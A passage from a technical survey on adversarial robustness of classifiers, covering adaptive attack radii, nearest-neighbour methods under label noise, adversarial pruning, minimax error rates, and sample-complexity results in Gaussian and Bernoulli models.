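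The same analysis suggests increasing the radius gradually when training at large radii. A network trained against ℓ∞ attacks at a fixed radius of 24/255 had an accuracy of about 11% on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, barely better than guessing. When Ding and colleagues instead raised the radius from zero over the first 50 passes through the training data, accuracy reached 58%. The experiments on Planes used a similarly extreme radius from the start, so a gradual increase might have helped there too.

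On CIFAR-10, one of their networks reached a robust accuracy of 47.18% at 8/255, slightly more than the 46.47% of a network trained at that fixed radius. At 16/255 the lead was larger, 18.9% against 12.3%. AutoAttack later reduced the 47.18% to 41.44%, below the 44.04% of the network of Mądry and colleagues under the same attack. AutoAttack reduced the ℓ2 result only from 66.18% to 66.09%.

*Instance adaptive adversarial training* uses a simpler rule. After a warm-up at a fixed radius, it attacks each image at slightly more than that image's current radius. If the network gives the right label, the radius grows. If the network gives the wrong label there but the right one at the current radius, the radius stays the same. Otherwise it shrinks. On CIFAR-10 this raised accuracy on unaltered images from 83.2% to 87.3% and lowered robust accuracy from 42.4% to 41.2%.

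The loss of robustness to large attacks was greater on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, where the comparison network had trained at a fixed radius of 16/255. Adaptive radii raised accuracy on unaltered images from 51.0% to 62.7% and robust accuracy at 4/255 from 50.9% to 61.5%, but robust accuracy at 16/255 fell from 35.8% to 22.7%. The rule lowers robustness to large attacks on difficult images while raising accuracy elsewhere.

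Both methods set the radius from the network's behaviour, while a Voronoi cell depends only on the training data. The two methods therefore don't rely on pixel distance as a guide to class. But they give a small radius to an image that is hard for the network to classify, even if every image of another class is far away.

Two more methods vary the radius. *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) ranks the training examples by the network's confidence and sets each example's radius by its rank, instead of using the usual 8/255 for all. It also adjusts the training labels according to the network's current accuracy, so that training does not reinforce the network's mistakes. *Taming the Long Tail* (2026) sets one radius per class for data in which some classes have far fewer examples than others. For a simple model with normally distributed features, it derives the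 radii that remove the classifier's bias between classes.

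## Nearest neighbours when classes overlap or labels are noisy

The density conditions assume that the classes are 2ρ apart and that every training label is correct. With K = 1, the nearest-neighbour classifier depends heavily on the second assumption, because it applies each wrong label to a whole Voronoi cell. If the earlier circles of radius 1 and 3 each have 1,000 random training points and 1% of the labels are wrong, the inner circle has about ten mislabelled points. The classifier mislabels only about 1% of unaltered inputs on that circle, but an attacker with ε = 0.1 can reach the cell of a mislabelled point from about 27% of them. More data at the same error rate makes the classifier less robust, and with 10,000 training points per circle this share rises to about 96%.

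### Why a fixed K fails

Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*, studied data in which an input x has label 1 with probability p(x) and label 0 otherwise. Overlapping classes or labelling errors can make p(x) fall strictly between 0 and 1. No classifier is more accurate than the Bayes-optimal rule, which gives each input its more probable label.

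The robustness radius of a classifier at x is the distance from x to the nearest input that the classifier labels differently. Astuteness at radius ε is the probability that the classifier labels a random input correctly and has a robustness radius of at least ε there. Apart from borderline cases, astuteness is robust accuracy measured over the whole distribution.

They proved that if K stays constant while n grows, the robustness radius shrinks to zero wherever both labels are possible. (The proof assumes that p is continuous and that the data have a density near x.) Mark out m small, separate balls close to x. Once n is large enough, each ball contains at least K training points, so the K nearest neighbours of its centre all lie inside it. The labels in different balls are independent. If p is at least p₀ in this area, all K labels in a given ball are 1 with probability at least p₀ᴷ. The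 probability that this happens in none of the balls is at most

(1 − p₀ᴷ)ᵐ,

which goes to zero as m grows. The same holds for label 0, so the classifier gives both labels arbitrarily close to x.

A moderate K only delays the problem. With K = 5 and 10% of labels wrong, a given group of five neighbours has a 0.86% chance of having mostly wrong labels. Among 1,000 separate groups, the chance that at least one does is about 99.98%.

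If 10% of labels are wrong in every region, the robust accuracy of the 1-nearest-neighbour classifier approaches zero for every ε above zero as the training set grows. Ordinary accuracy barely reveals this, because on equally noisy test labels it approaches 82%, compared with 90% for the Bayes-optimal rule.

### How fast K must grow

A larger K averages out the wrong labels. Since the attacker can choose any point near x, the average has to be reliable around all of these points at once. Wang and colleagues proved that K of order √(dn log n) is enough. More precisely, they require

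K ≥ C√(dn log n)/Δ

for some constant C, where Δ is the margin by which p must stay above or below ½ around every point the attacker can reach. As n grows, Δ can shrink to zero, and the inputs at which the classifier withstands attacks of size ε approach those at which the Bayes-optimal rule does.

Without C and Δ, this K is about 174 for 2,000 points in the plane and about 40,800 for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. Wang and colleagues considered it too large to use and left open whether K needs to be this large.

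The factor √n in the required K seems unnecessary. The proof bounds the error in the number of neighbours with label 1 by roughly √(K d log n), up to constants. The majority is safe when this bound is below ΔK, which requires only that K be of order d log n/Δ². The factor √n appears because the proof then uses a cruder condition. For CIFAR-10 the smaller K is no more practical, since d log n is about 33,000 even before dividing by Δ².

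Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness*, found the exact growth condition for a slightly different target, the neighbourhood-preserving Bayes-optimal rule. This rule agrees with the Bayes-optimal rule on the data and gives any other input the label of the nearest part of the data. When the classes are separated and the labels are clean, its boundary is the decision axis.

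The target protects each data point x against moves to any location closer to x than to data whose more probable label differs from x's. The attack radius therefore isn't fixed, and isolated regions get more protection. Where data fill the space, the target protects x only halfway to the boundary.

K-nearest-neighbour classification converges to this rule on every distribution if K grows faster than log n but slower than n. The first condition cannot be weakened, because if K is at most a constant times log n, convergence fails when inputs are uniform between 0 and 1 and p(x) = x.

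The threshold is log n because roughly n groups of neighbours must all have the correct majority, and the chance that a group has the wrong one falls exponentially with its size, K. On a stretch of a line where the correct label has probability 0.9, that chance is about 0.6ᴷ. Wrong majorities disappear if n·0.6ᴷ goes to zero, which requires K to be above about 2 ln n. Where the correct label has probability 0.6, the same calculation gives about 49 ln n. The multiplier grows without limit as the probability approaches ½. When p(x) = x, the probability gets arbitrarily close to ½, so no fixed multiple of log n is enough.

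### Methods that are robust on separated data

Instead of using a large K, one can clean the training set until the classes are separated again. This helps only if the method applied afterwards is robust on separated data, and some methods are not.

*When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?* (Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri, 2020) gives a general condition for methods that classify by a weighted vote of the training labels. For distances a < b, suppose an attacker can move a random input X by up to a. Under the worst such move, the total weight on training points farther than b from the attacked point must tend to zero on average as n grows. Charles Stone's 1977 theorem on convergence to the Bayes-optimal accuracy has a similar requirement, but only at X itself.

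If this condition holds for every a < b, the method's robust accuracy on r-separated data approaches 100% for every attack radius below r. Suppose the attacker moves an input of class A by r − γ, for some small γ. Training points of the other class are more than 2r from the original input, so they are more than r + γ from the attacked point. With a = r − γ and b = r, the condition implies that nearly all the weight is on training points within r of the attacked point, which all belong to class A.

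Nearest-neighbour classifiers meet the condition, even with K = 1, as long as K/n goes to zero. Once K training points lie within b − a of the original input, the attacked point's K nearest neighbours all lie within b of the attacked point. For K = 1, a = ε and b = ρ, this is the density condition for the ball-based learner, δ ≤ ρ − ε. The proof uses a cover twice as fine as nearest neighbour needs, which makes no difference in the limit.

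Kernel classifiers give every training point a vote that falls with distance, at a rate set by a bandwidth h that shrinks as n grows. They meet the condition if the vote falls faster than any power of the distance, as a bell curve does. One of the paper's data sets shows why a slower decline can fail. One class, with 10% of the data, sits at −1 and the other, with 90%, at 1, so ρ = 1. If votes fall as the inverse square of the distance, the boundary lies where

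0.1/s² = 0.9/(2 − s)²,

with s the distance from the smaller class. The solution is s = 0.5, half the reach, and more data does not move it. With a bell curve, the boundary approaches the midpoint as h shrinks.

A histogram classifier can fail to be robust even though its accuracy approaches 100%. It splits the input space into cells, keeps halving any cell with too many training points (along each coordinate, if there are several), and gives each cell the majority label of its training points. Suppose class A is uniform between 0 and ¼, class B is uniform between ½ and 1, and the two are equally common. With enough data, the classifier creates a cell from ¼ to ½. This cell contains no training points, so it keeps the default label, which here is B.

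An attacker with ε = 0.1 can move any class A input that lies above 0.15 into this empty cell. These inputs are 40% of class A and 20% of all data, so robust accuracy stays at 80% however large n is. The reach is 0.125, so a nearest-neighbour classifier is robust to the same attack everywhere once its training set is a δ-cover with δ < 0.05.

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri saw the same contrast on two interleaved half-moons with clean labels. At an ℓ∞ attack radius of 0.1, nearest neighbour's robust accuracy approached 100% as the training set grew, while the histogram's approached 50%.

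### Pruning the training set

Wang and colleagues combined cleaning with K = 1. Their algorithm has a separation distance s, a margin Δ and a failure probability ζ.

1. For each training point, average the labels of its 3 ln(2n/ζ)/Δ² nearest training points. If the average is above ½ + Δ or below ½ − Δ, the majority label is the point's confident label. Otherwise it has none.
2. Mark a point as safe if its own label matches its confident label and every training point within s has the same confident label.
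3. Keep all the safe points, and as many others as possible while points with different labels stay more than s apart.
4. Give each new input the label of the closest point kept.

The guarantee covers inputs well inside a region where one label is clearly more likely, provided the data there are dense enough that a safe point lies within τ of the input. As in the proof of the density conditions, the triangle inequality shows that the classifier withstands attacks of size up to s/2 − τ. Here τ corresponds to the cover radius. Wrong labels elsewhere in the training set do not weaken the guarantee.

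Wang and colleagues state the guaranteed radius as s − 2τ, which is twice as large and can't be right in general. If a safe point lies at 0 and the nearest kept point of the other class lies just beyond s, the boundary is at about s/2.

The algorithm was tested on noisy half-moons (2,000 training points in the plane), handwritten 1s and 7s (2,000 images) and the age of abalones (500 shellfish with seven measurements each). It was compared with ordinary 1-nearest-neighbour and with versions that also stored attacked copies of the training points. When the attacker knew the classifier, the algorithm did best at every attack radius on the half-moons and abalones. On the digits, it did slightly worse than the others against small attacks and better against large ones.

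These tests used Δ = 0.45, so a confident label required more than 95% agreement among about 157 neighbours (about 136 in the abalone data). Few points in that noisy dataset can have met this standard, so most of the benefit there probably came from the separation step.

In *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2019) used only the separation step, which they called adversarial pruning. It removes as few training points as possible to leave the classes 2r apart, then trains any method on the rest.

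Finding these points is a minimum vertex cover problem on a graph where each training point is a vertex and an edge joins any two points that have different labels and are too close together. The goal is to remove the fewest vertices so that no edges remain. With two classes, every edge runs between the classes, so the minimum vertex cover has the same size as the largest set of edges that share no vertex (a maximum matching). The Hopcroft–Karp algorithm finds such a matching in time proportional to the number of edges times √n. With three or more classes the problem is NP-hard, but an approximate solution still separates the classes, though it may remove more points than necessary.

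For example, suppose class A has points at 0, 1 and 3 on a line, class B has points at 1.8 and 4, and points from different classes must be at least 1.5 apart. Three pairs are too close: 1 and 1.8, 1.8 and 3, and 3 and 4. The first and last pairs share no point, so at least two points must be removed. Removing two is enough, and there are three ways to choose them.

| Points removed | Points kept | Nearest-neighbour boundary |
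|---|---|---|
| 1.8 and 3 | A at 0 and 1, B at 4 | 2.5 |
| 1.8 and 4 | A at 0, 1 and 3 | none, every input is A |
| 1 and 3 | A at 0, B at 1.8 and 4 | 0.9 |

All three results satisfy the separation requirement but lead to very different classifiers. Wang and colleagues protected the safe points first because they considered the largest separated subset unstable, even for large n.

Yang and colleagues also argued for a different target from the Bayes-optimal rule, which may not be robust. If the more probable label alternates every quarter of the attack radius, an attacker can change the Bayes-optimal label of every input. The Bayes-optimal rule then has zero robust accuracy, while a classifier that always gives the same label reaches about 50%. Their alternative, the r-optimal classifier, has the highest possible robust accuracy at radius r. It is based on one region per label, with the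 regions at least 2r apart and chosen to maximize the probability that a random example falls in the region of its own label. Pruning solves the same problem on the training set.

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri proved that pruning works for any distribution. After pruning, if K/n goes to zero, the robust accuracy of K-nearest-neighbour classification at any radius below r approaches or exceeds the best possible at r. Even K = 1 is enough, so pruning can replace a growing K. But r has to be chosen in advance, and the r-optimal classifier may have lower ordinary accuracy where the classes are close.

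Yang and colleagues compared the average size of the smallest successful attack with and without each defence on nine two-class data sets. For 1-nearest-neighbour, pruning multiplied this average by between 1.19 and 4.69. The algorithm of Wang and colleagues tied with pruning on four data sets and did worse on five. Adversarial training, which for nearest neighbours means storing attacked copies of the training points, reduced robustness on eight of the nine.

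These attack sizes were exact, because Yang and colleagues searched every Voronoi cell with a different label for the point closest to the input. Wang and colleagues had earlier used an attack that moves the input straight towards training points of the other class. Against undefended 1-nearest-neighbour on handwritten 1s and 7s, this straight-line attack needed an average change of 0.161 and the exact search needed 0.070, so the earlier tests probably overstated robustness.

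The comparison doesn't measure any accuracy lost to pruning, because it counts only test inputs that each classifier labels correctly. Even a classifier that gave every input the same label would have an unlimited score.

### Error rates under attack

Most of these results describe the limit as the training set grows. The theorem on fixed K and both sets of results by Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri give no training-set size that guarantees robust accuracy within a given distance of its limit.

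Wang and colleagues have results for finite n, but most contain unspecified constants. Their one explicit bound is for clean labels. In the plane with K = 1, it requires about 1.2 billion examples to guarantee robustness with 90% probability wherever the nearest 1% of the data around every attacked point has a single label. By the simpler covering argument for random training sets, about 700 examples are enough to put at least one in each of 100 equally likely balls with 90% probability. For separated classes, the density condition with a random cover is therefore more useful.

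More recent work gives minimax rates, which describe how the error of the best possible method falls with n on the hardest distribution in some class. Peng and Yang (2024), in *Minimax rates of convergence for nonparametric regression under adversarial attacks*, started with regression, where the output is a number instead of a label. They showed that the minimax error under attack is, up to constants, the minimax error without an attack plus the largest amount by which the true function varies within the attacker's reach. The second term remains even when the function is known, because the best prediction is then halfway between the function's highest and lowest values within that reach.

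Peng and Yang (2025), in *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression*, extended this to average error. For functions that change at most in proportion to distance, the rate is

ε + n^(−1/(2+d)).

The attack matters only when ε exceeds the second term. Ignoring constants, this threshold is 0.1 for 10,000 examples in two dimensions and 0.61 for 50,000 examples in 20 dimensions. In high dimensions, the ordinary error is so large that a moderate attack adds little to it.

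In classification, a small change can flip the label, so the boundary needs separate treatment. Zhang and colleagues measure how far a classifier's robust error exceeds the ordinary error of the Bayes-optimal rule. They first proved that this excess is at most the sum of the classifier's ordinary excess error and the probability that it gives both labels within ε of a random input, and at least half that sum.

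Their rate depends on the smoothness β of p(x) and on an exponent α that describes how rarely p(x) is close to ½. The probability that p(x) is within t of ½ is at most of order tᵅ. If αβ < 1, the smallest achievable excess is of order

n^(−β(1+α)/(2β+d)) + ε^(β(1+α)/(β+1)).

If αβ > 1, the second term is ε. If p is rougher in some directions than in others, the second term depends only on the roughest direction.

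The attack term comes from places where p crosses ½ and returns over a short width h. If a classifier keeps the same label across such a dip, this adds ordinary errors of order h^(β+1), since the dip is h wide and of order h^β deep. If it changes label within the dip, this creates a boundary and exposes a share of inputs of order ε to attack. The two amounts are equal at h = ε^(1/(β+1)). A distribution can contain about h^(αβ−1) dips of this width, and multiplying this number by ε gives the attack term.

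With one input dimension, β = 1 and α = ½, the rate is n^(−1/2) + ε^(3/4). For n = 10,000 and ε = 0.01, the two terms are 0.01 and 0.032, and more data reduces only the first. But when classes are separated and labels are clean, a dense enough training set removes all robust error for any ε below ρ. Zhang and colleagues exclude that case by assuming that the data fill the whole cube of possible inputs. This assumption is also why their rate contains d instead of the manifold dimension k.

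A classifier that divides the cube into cells and fits a polynomial to the labels in each attains the rate. When the attack term dominates, the cells must have a width of order ε^(1/(β+1)), much larger than ε, so that the classifier smooths away dips that are not worth fitting. This smoothing lowers ordinary accuracy. In the same one-dimensional example with ε = n^(−1/2), a method with the best ordinary rate has a larger robust excess error than the cell-based classifier, by a factor of order n^(1/24). Even for a million examples, n^(1/24) is only about 1.8.

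*Predictive Power of Nearest Neighbors Algorithm under Random Perturbation* (2020) gives a rate for nearest neighbours when test inputs are changed at random. The excess error is of the order of the larger of n^(−β(1+α)/(2β+d)) and ε^(β(1+α)), and no method has a better rate. The first term is the same as under worst-case attack, but the second is much smaller. With β = 1, α = ½ and ε = 0.01, the second term is 0.001 under random changes and 0.032 under worst-case attack. The paper finds the same order for one special adversarial attack, but that attack does not adapt to the fitted classifier, so it can't exploit the classifier's mistakes.

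Zhang and colleagues also compared their classifier with both pruning methods on 569 breast-tumour records, using three measurements per tumour. They trained every method for an attack radius of 0.08, and the table gives each method's test error averaged over 17 radii from 0 to 0.08.

| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Polynomial classifier of Zhang and colleagues | 6.4% |
| Neural network, adversarial training | 6.8% |
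| Neural network, TRADES (a variant that also rewards accuracy on unaltered inputs) | 7.0% |
| Adversarial pruning with K nearest neighbours | 8.9% |
| Pruned 1-nearest-neighbour of Wang and colleagues | 9.6% |

Both nearest-neighbour methods had higher errors than the polynomial classifier at every radius, and higher average errors than the adversarially trained networks. The theoretical advantage of nearest neighbours on separated classes evidently does not extend to every data set with overlapping classes, even in three dimensions, where nearest neighbours should do well.

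## A simple distribution on which every robust learner needs more data

The theorem of Khoury and Hadfield-Menell compares two learners, so it leaves open whether a third could need less data than either. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved a lower bound that applies to all learners. On their distribution, one example is enough for an ordinary error of 1%, but the number of examples needed for robustness to a modest ℓ∞ attack grows with the input dimension d.

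### Two Gaussian clouds

In their Gaussian model, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input is

x = yθ + noise.

Here θ is an unknown vector of length √d, rather than a network's weights as it was earlier, so its coordinates have a typical size of 1. The noise in each coordinate is independent and normal, with standard deviation σ, so the two classes are round clouds centred at θ and −θ. Schmidt and colleagues let σ grow in proportion to d^(1/4), which makes the noise in high dimensions much larger than a typical coordinate of θ.

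A linear classifier labels x by the sign of w·x, where the weight vector w has length 1. The product y(w·x) is normal with mean w·θ and standard deviation σ, so the error is below 1% if w·θ is at least 2.33σ.

A classifier can learn from a single example (x, y) by using yx, scaled to length 1, as its weight vector w. The noise in yx has length about σ√d, σ times the length of θ, but in high dimensions it is nearly at right angles to θ. The weak signals in many coordinates add up, giving w·θ ≈ √d/√(1 + σ²), or roughly √d/σ when σ is large. The condition for 1% error becomes √d/σ ≥ 2.33σ, so one example is enough for σ up to about 0.66·d^(1/4).

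An ℓ∞ attacker can exploit the same addition, as Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out, and lower y(w·x) by up to ε√d. For a classifier learned from one example, y(w·x) averages only about √d/σ, so the classifier withstands attacks only up to a radius of order d^(−1/4).

Averaging yx over n examples reduces the noise to σ/√n per coordinate. The robust error is then below 1% if

√d/√(1 + σ²/n) − ε√d ≥ 2.33σ.

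The right-hand side is of order d^(1/4), much smaller than √d, so for large d the condition is essentially 1/√(1 + σ²/n) > ε. For small ε, this means n > ε²σ², which is of order ε²√d. Schmidt and colleagues proved that this many examples are enough for any ε up to ¼.

### Why no learner can avoid the cost

Under their lower bound, any learner given fewer than order ε²√d / log d examples has an average robust error of almost 50%. The average is over a random θ whose coordinates are independent standard normal variables. The proof works out what can be learned about θ from the training set, then lets the attacker erase that information.

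1. After n examples, the best estimate of θ is the average of yx, multiplied by n/(n + σ²). Call this estimate m.
2. To someone who has seen only the training set, a new input of class +1 comes from a Gaussian cloud centred at m. An input of class −1 comes from a cloud of the same shape centred at −m.
3. If no coordinate of m is larger than ε, the attacker can subtract m from every input of class +1 and add it to every input of class −1. Both clouds are now centred at zero and are identical, so any classifier is wrong half the time on average.
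4. Each coordinate of m has a standard deviation of √(n/(n + σ²)), and the largest of d such coordinates is about √(2 ln d) times that. It stays below ε if n is less than about ε²σ²/(2 ln d).

When σ² is of order √d, this gives the stated bound. The attacker needs to know the training set but not the classifier, and changes every input from a given class in the same way. The same changes therefore fool every learner trained on those examples, much as adversarial examples made for one network often fool another.

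The main theorems leave their constants unspecified, so they show how the amount of data needed grows but don't give actual numbers. The table gives direct calculations for ε = 0.25 and the largest σ for which one example gives 1% ordinary error. The third column assumes that every coordinate of θ is 1 or −1. The last column uses the random θ from the proof and gives the largest n for which the bound guarantees an average robust error of at least 25%.

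| Dimension d | Noise σ | Examples for 1% robust error, by averaging | Examples proved too few for any learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 4.8 | 5 | none |
| 10,000 | 6.5 | 6 | none |
| 1,000,000 | 20.7 | 29 | 1 |
| 100,000,000 | 65.6 | 208 | 8 |

Each hundredfold increase in d should eventually multiply the number of examples by 10, but the growth is slower at first. At the dimension of CIFAR-10 images, robust learning takes five examples instead of one, and the lower bound is too weak to prove anything. The model shows that robust learning must need more data than standard learning once d is large enough, but it does not predict that robust image classifiers need √3,072, or about 55, times as much data.

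The bound applies to every learning method, including nearest-neighbour classifiers and networks trained on balls. In that respect it is much stronger than the ball argument, which shows only that one guarantee needs a denser training set than another. The two results also concern different data. Gaussian clouds overlap, so their reach is zero and no density condition applies. The amount of data needed in the Gaussian model grows as a power of d, because a learner has only one vector to estimate, while the size of a cover grows exponentially with the manifold dimension k.

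Since the bound averages over θ, a learner with prior knowledge of θ can beat it. Schmidt and colleagues pointed out that a network's architecture contains some such knowledge about images, and that the noise in real images may be smaller than in the model. Researchers still use the model as a theoretical test case. For example, *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses it to argue that about √d unlabelled examples can supply the extra data a robust learner needs.

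### Binary features

Schmidt and colleagues built a second model, the Bernoulli model, in which the extra data needed for robustness depends on the type of classifier. Every coordinate of θ and of x is 1 or −1. Each coordinate of x matches yθ with probability ½ + τ, where τ is of order d^(−1/4).

Again, one example is enough for 1% ordinary error. With d = 10,000 and τ = 0.076, each coordinate matches its class pattern 57.6% of the time. Two examples of the same class then agree on about 5,116 coordinates, and two of opposite classes on about 4,884. The standard deviation of each count is 50, so comparing a new input with a single stored example gives the right label 99% of the time.

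Small perturbations can defeat a linear classifier on these data. Even with weights equal to θ, its average score y(θ·x) is 2τd, and an attacker can lower the score by εd. The classifier therefore fails once ε exceeds about 2τ, or 0.15 in this example, although the coordinates of opposite classes are 2 apart. Beyond 3τ, every linear classifier has a robust error of at least one sixth, however much data it is trained on.

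For ε below 3τ, a linear classifier needs at least order ε²d / log d examples to do much better than guessing. The result only covers ε up to order d^(−1/4), where ε²d is of order √d, as in the Gaussian model. It therefore doesn't show that the number of examples must grow in proportion to d / log d when ε is fixed.

Thresholding removes the need for extra data. If the classifier first replaces every positive coordinate with 1 and every negative one with −1, it undoes any attack with ε below 1. The rule learned from one example then has 1% robust error, the same as its ordinary error. The two models therefore need about the same amount of data for ordinary classification but very different amounts for robust classification.

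### The experiments of 2018

A gap between training and test accuracy under attack motivated the theory. Schmidt and colleagues adversarially trained a network on CIFAR-10 that classified almost all its training images correctly under attack, but only 47% of test images. Its ordinary test accuracy was about 87%. The 47% was the best published result at the time, though it is far below today's best. On MNIST, robust test accuracy was around 90%, close to robust training accuracy.

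The networks trained on densely sampled planes made errors inside their training balls. The attack found errors in almost none of the CIFAR-10 network's training balls, but that network made errors near new images, as one would expect from too little data.

Schmidt and colleagues measured the effect of training-set size by training networks on nested subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, which has more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers. For each subset and attack radius, they reported the best result over several training radii and, for SVHN, two network sizes. On all three data sets, the networks needed many more examples to reach a given accuracy under attack than without one. On SVHN, ordinary accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did. The networks trained with the largest radius were the most robust at almost every test radius.

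These curves support the general claim that robustness needs more data, but they don't test the √d law, because each data set has a fixed dimension. They also come from particular networks tested against a 20-step gradient attack, while the theorem covers all learners. Xiong and colleagues cautioned in their survey that most formal results on data and robustness rest on simple synthetic distributions with unrealistic assumptions.

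More specifically, the Bernoulli model implies that thresholding should help on nearly black-and-white images. Schmidt and colleagues replaced the first layer of their MNIST network with two fixed filters, which output max(0, x − ε) and max(0, x − 1 + ε) for a pixel value x between 0 and 1. When ε is below ½, both outputs stay at zero if an attacker raises a black pixel by up to ε.

The filters greatly reduced the number of examples needed for robust accuracy on MNIST. Even with ordinary training, the network came close to the best known robustness at ε = 0.1. On CIFAR-10, where pixels take many intermediate values, thresholding made no significant difference. Both results fit the theory and suggest that success on MNIST is weak evidence of success on harder images.

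### Sharper results for Gaussian classes

The averaging classifier achieves 1% error in the setting of Schmidt and colleagues, but it does not always approach the best robust classifier. Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020), in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, found the best rate at which a learner can approach that classifier, for any norm and any two Gaussian classes with the same covariance.

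The optimal robust classifier is the ordinary optimal classifier for a harder problem, in which the attacker has already moved the two class centres as close together as ε allows. For ℓ∞ attacks and round clouds, this moves every coordinate of θ towards zero by ε and sets any coordinate smaller than ε in size to zero. Averaging keeps those small coordinates, which do more harm than good under attack. In a 50-dimensional simulation, the robust error of averaging levelled off above the optimum, while the robust error of an estimator that shrinks the centres kept approaching the optimum.

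Let S be the distance that remains between the shifted centres, measured in standard deviations of the noise. The lowest possible robust error is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds S/2. Dan and colleagues proved that the best learner exceeds this error by about

e^(−S²/8) · d/n,

up to lower-order terms in the exponent.

The direction of θ can matter as much as its length. Suppose the noise has standard deviation 1, θ has length 6, and the attacker can change each coordinate by up to 6/√d. If θ is spread evenly over all coordinates, the attacker can cancel it completely, and no classifier does better than guessing. In high dimensions, the same attack has little effect if θ lies along a single coordinate, and the best robust error is about one in a billion.

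With ℓ2 attacks and the same noise, the formula implies that the robust excess error is about e^(ε‖θ‖ − ε²/2) times the ordinary excess error. For ‖θ‖ = 3, this factor is 1.3 at ε = 0.1 and 12 at ε = 1. Depending on how ε and ‖θ‖ grow with d, the factor can stay constant, grow as a power of d or grow exponentially.

*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) finds a √d gap for a very different learner, a simplified version of the transformer networks behind language models that receives labelled examples as part of its input instead of through training. The noise stays constant as d grows, but the attack can cancel all but a constant part of the distance between the classes. The learner needs only one example to get close to the best ordinary error, but order √d examples to get close to the best robust error.

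The averaging calculation explains this number. With n examples, the error in the estimated direction lowers w·θ by an amount of order √d/n. Without an attack, w·θ is of order √d, so this reduction matters little. An attack leaves only a constant amount of w·θ, so n must be of order √d to keep the reduction below that amount.

### Linear boundaries between separated classes

All these Gaussian results concern overlapping classes, where even the best classifier makes errors and makes more under attack. In *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data*, Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri (2020) observed that the gap found by Dan and colleagues depends on this increase in errors. The ratio of the excess errors with and without attack is roughly the ratio of the corresponding lowest possible errors. They asked whether a gap remains when some linear classifier makes no errors,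 even under attack.

Robust learning needs more data when the attack radius is as large as the separation between the classes allows. For every learning algorithm and every n, there is a distribution of this kind on which the average robust error is at least of order d/n. On the same distributions, the ordinary error of a maximum-margin classifier, which places a flat boundary as far as possible from both classes, is of order 1/n. Any flat boundary between the classes is accurate, but only one is fully robust at this attack radius. A learner needs examples near the facing edges of both classes to find it, and the number it needs grows with d.

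The gap disappears if the classes are farther apart than the attack requires. Suppose that a flat boundary stays at least γ away from every point the attacker can reach, and that these points lie within a region of diameter D. Bhattacharjee and colleagues proved that a simple form of adversarial training then has an average robust error of order

D²/(γ²n),

which does not depend on d.

Their algorithm, an adversarial perceptron, starts with all weights at zero. For each example in turn, it finds the worst allowed change and, if the classifier mislabels the changed point z, adds yz to the weights. By a classical argument, it makes at most on the order of D²/γ² corrections, whatever the dimension.

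For flat boundaries and ℓ2 attacks, γ is half the gap between the classes, minus ε, and plays the same role as ρ − ε in the density conditions. In both cases, the amount of data needed grows without limit as the attack radius approaches the largest that any classifier can withstand. But here it grows only as 1/γ², while the size of a cover grows as (ρ − ε)^(−k). As in the two-plates example, a learner that assumes a flat boundary does not have to cover the data.

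### When more data widens the gap or does harm

More data can also affect how well an adversarially trained classifier performs on unaltered inputs. Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, compared such a classifier with an ordinarily trained one in the Gaussian model. They limited every weight to a fixed range, such as −1 to 1, and used the loss −y(w·x), which falls as the correct label's score rises, instead of counting errors.

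Let u be the average of yx over the training set. Ordinary training sets each weight to 1 or −1, matching the sign of the same coordinate of u. Adversarial training does the same if that coordinate is larger than ε in absolute value. Otherwise it sets the weight to zero, because the attacker could turn any gain into a loss. The table shows the average score y(w·x) on unaltered inputs in one dimension, with θ = 1, σ = 2 and ε = 0.9.

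| Training examples | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.03 |
| 25 | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| 400 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.16 |

Both classifiers improve throughout, but the ordinary one improves faster at first. Chen and colleagues proved that whenever ε is smaller than every coordinate of θ, the gap between the classifiers grows at first and later shrinks to zero. When all the coordinates share one value, also written θ, the growth lasts until n is of order (σ/θ)² · log(1/(1 − ε/θ)), which increases without bound as ε approaches θ. If ε is larger than every coordinate, the gap keeps growing toward a finite limit.

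Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020) made a stronger claim about the same model in *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*. They reported that, for ε slightly below θ, the adversarially trained classifier itself first improves with more data, then gets worse, then improves again.

This result comes from a mistake in a formula that both papers use. When the coordinate of u is smaller than ε, the formula reverses the weight's sign, but the weight should be zero because a reversed weight has a higher adversarial loss. The mistake only doubles the gap in Chen and colleagues' paper, but it creates the temporary decline in Min and colleagues' paper. With the correct weights, performance on unaltered inputs improves steadily with n whenever ε is below θ. When ε is above θ, performance eventually gets worse because the classifier learns to ignore a feature that the attacker can reverse.

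The second example, which does not use the formula, places points of the two classes opposite each other at heights h and −h, in N columns spaced 1 apart, with h below ¼. The classifier's boundary is made of horizontal steps and stays at height zero except where the training set requires it to move. To protect a training point at height h against an ℓ∞ attack of radius ε, the boundary must drop to h − ε around it. If ε is above 2h, the boundary falls below −h, so the classifier mislabels the opposite point. Each newly seen column therefore adds to the expected error on unaltered inputs. The reach here is h, so the attack radius is more than twice what any classifier could withstand.

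Simulations by Min and colleagues suggest that more data can also do harm at smaller radii. In one dimension, with θ = σ = 1 and a cut-off as the classifier, ordinary error first rose and then fell as the training set grew, for ε between 0.7 and 1. For a support vector machine, a linear classifier with a different loss, test loss rose with more data at ε = 0.7 on two-dimensional data whose class centres had coordinates of size 1. The classes overlap heavily in both cases, and in the one-dimensional case even the best classifier mislabels 16% of unaltered inputs.

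## What can be guaranteed for any data distribution

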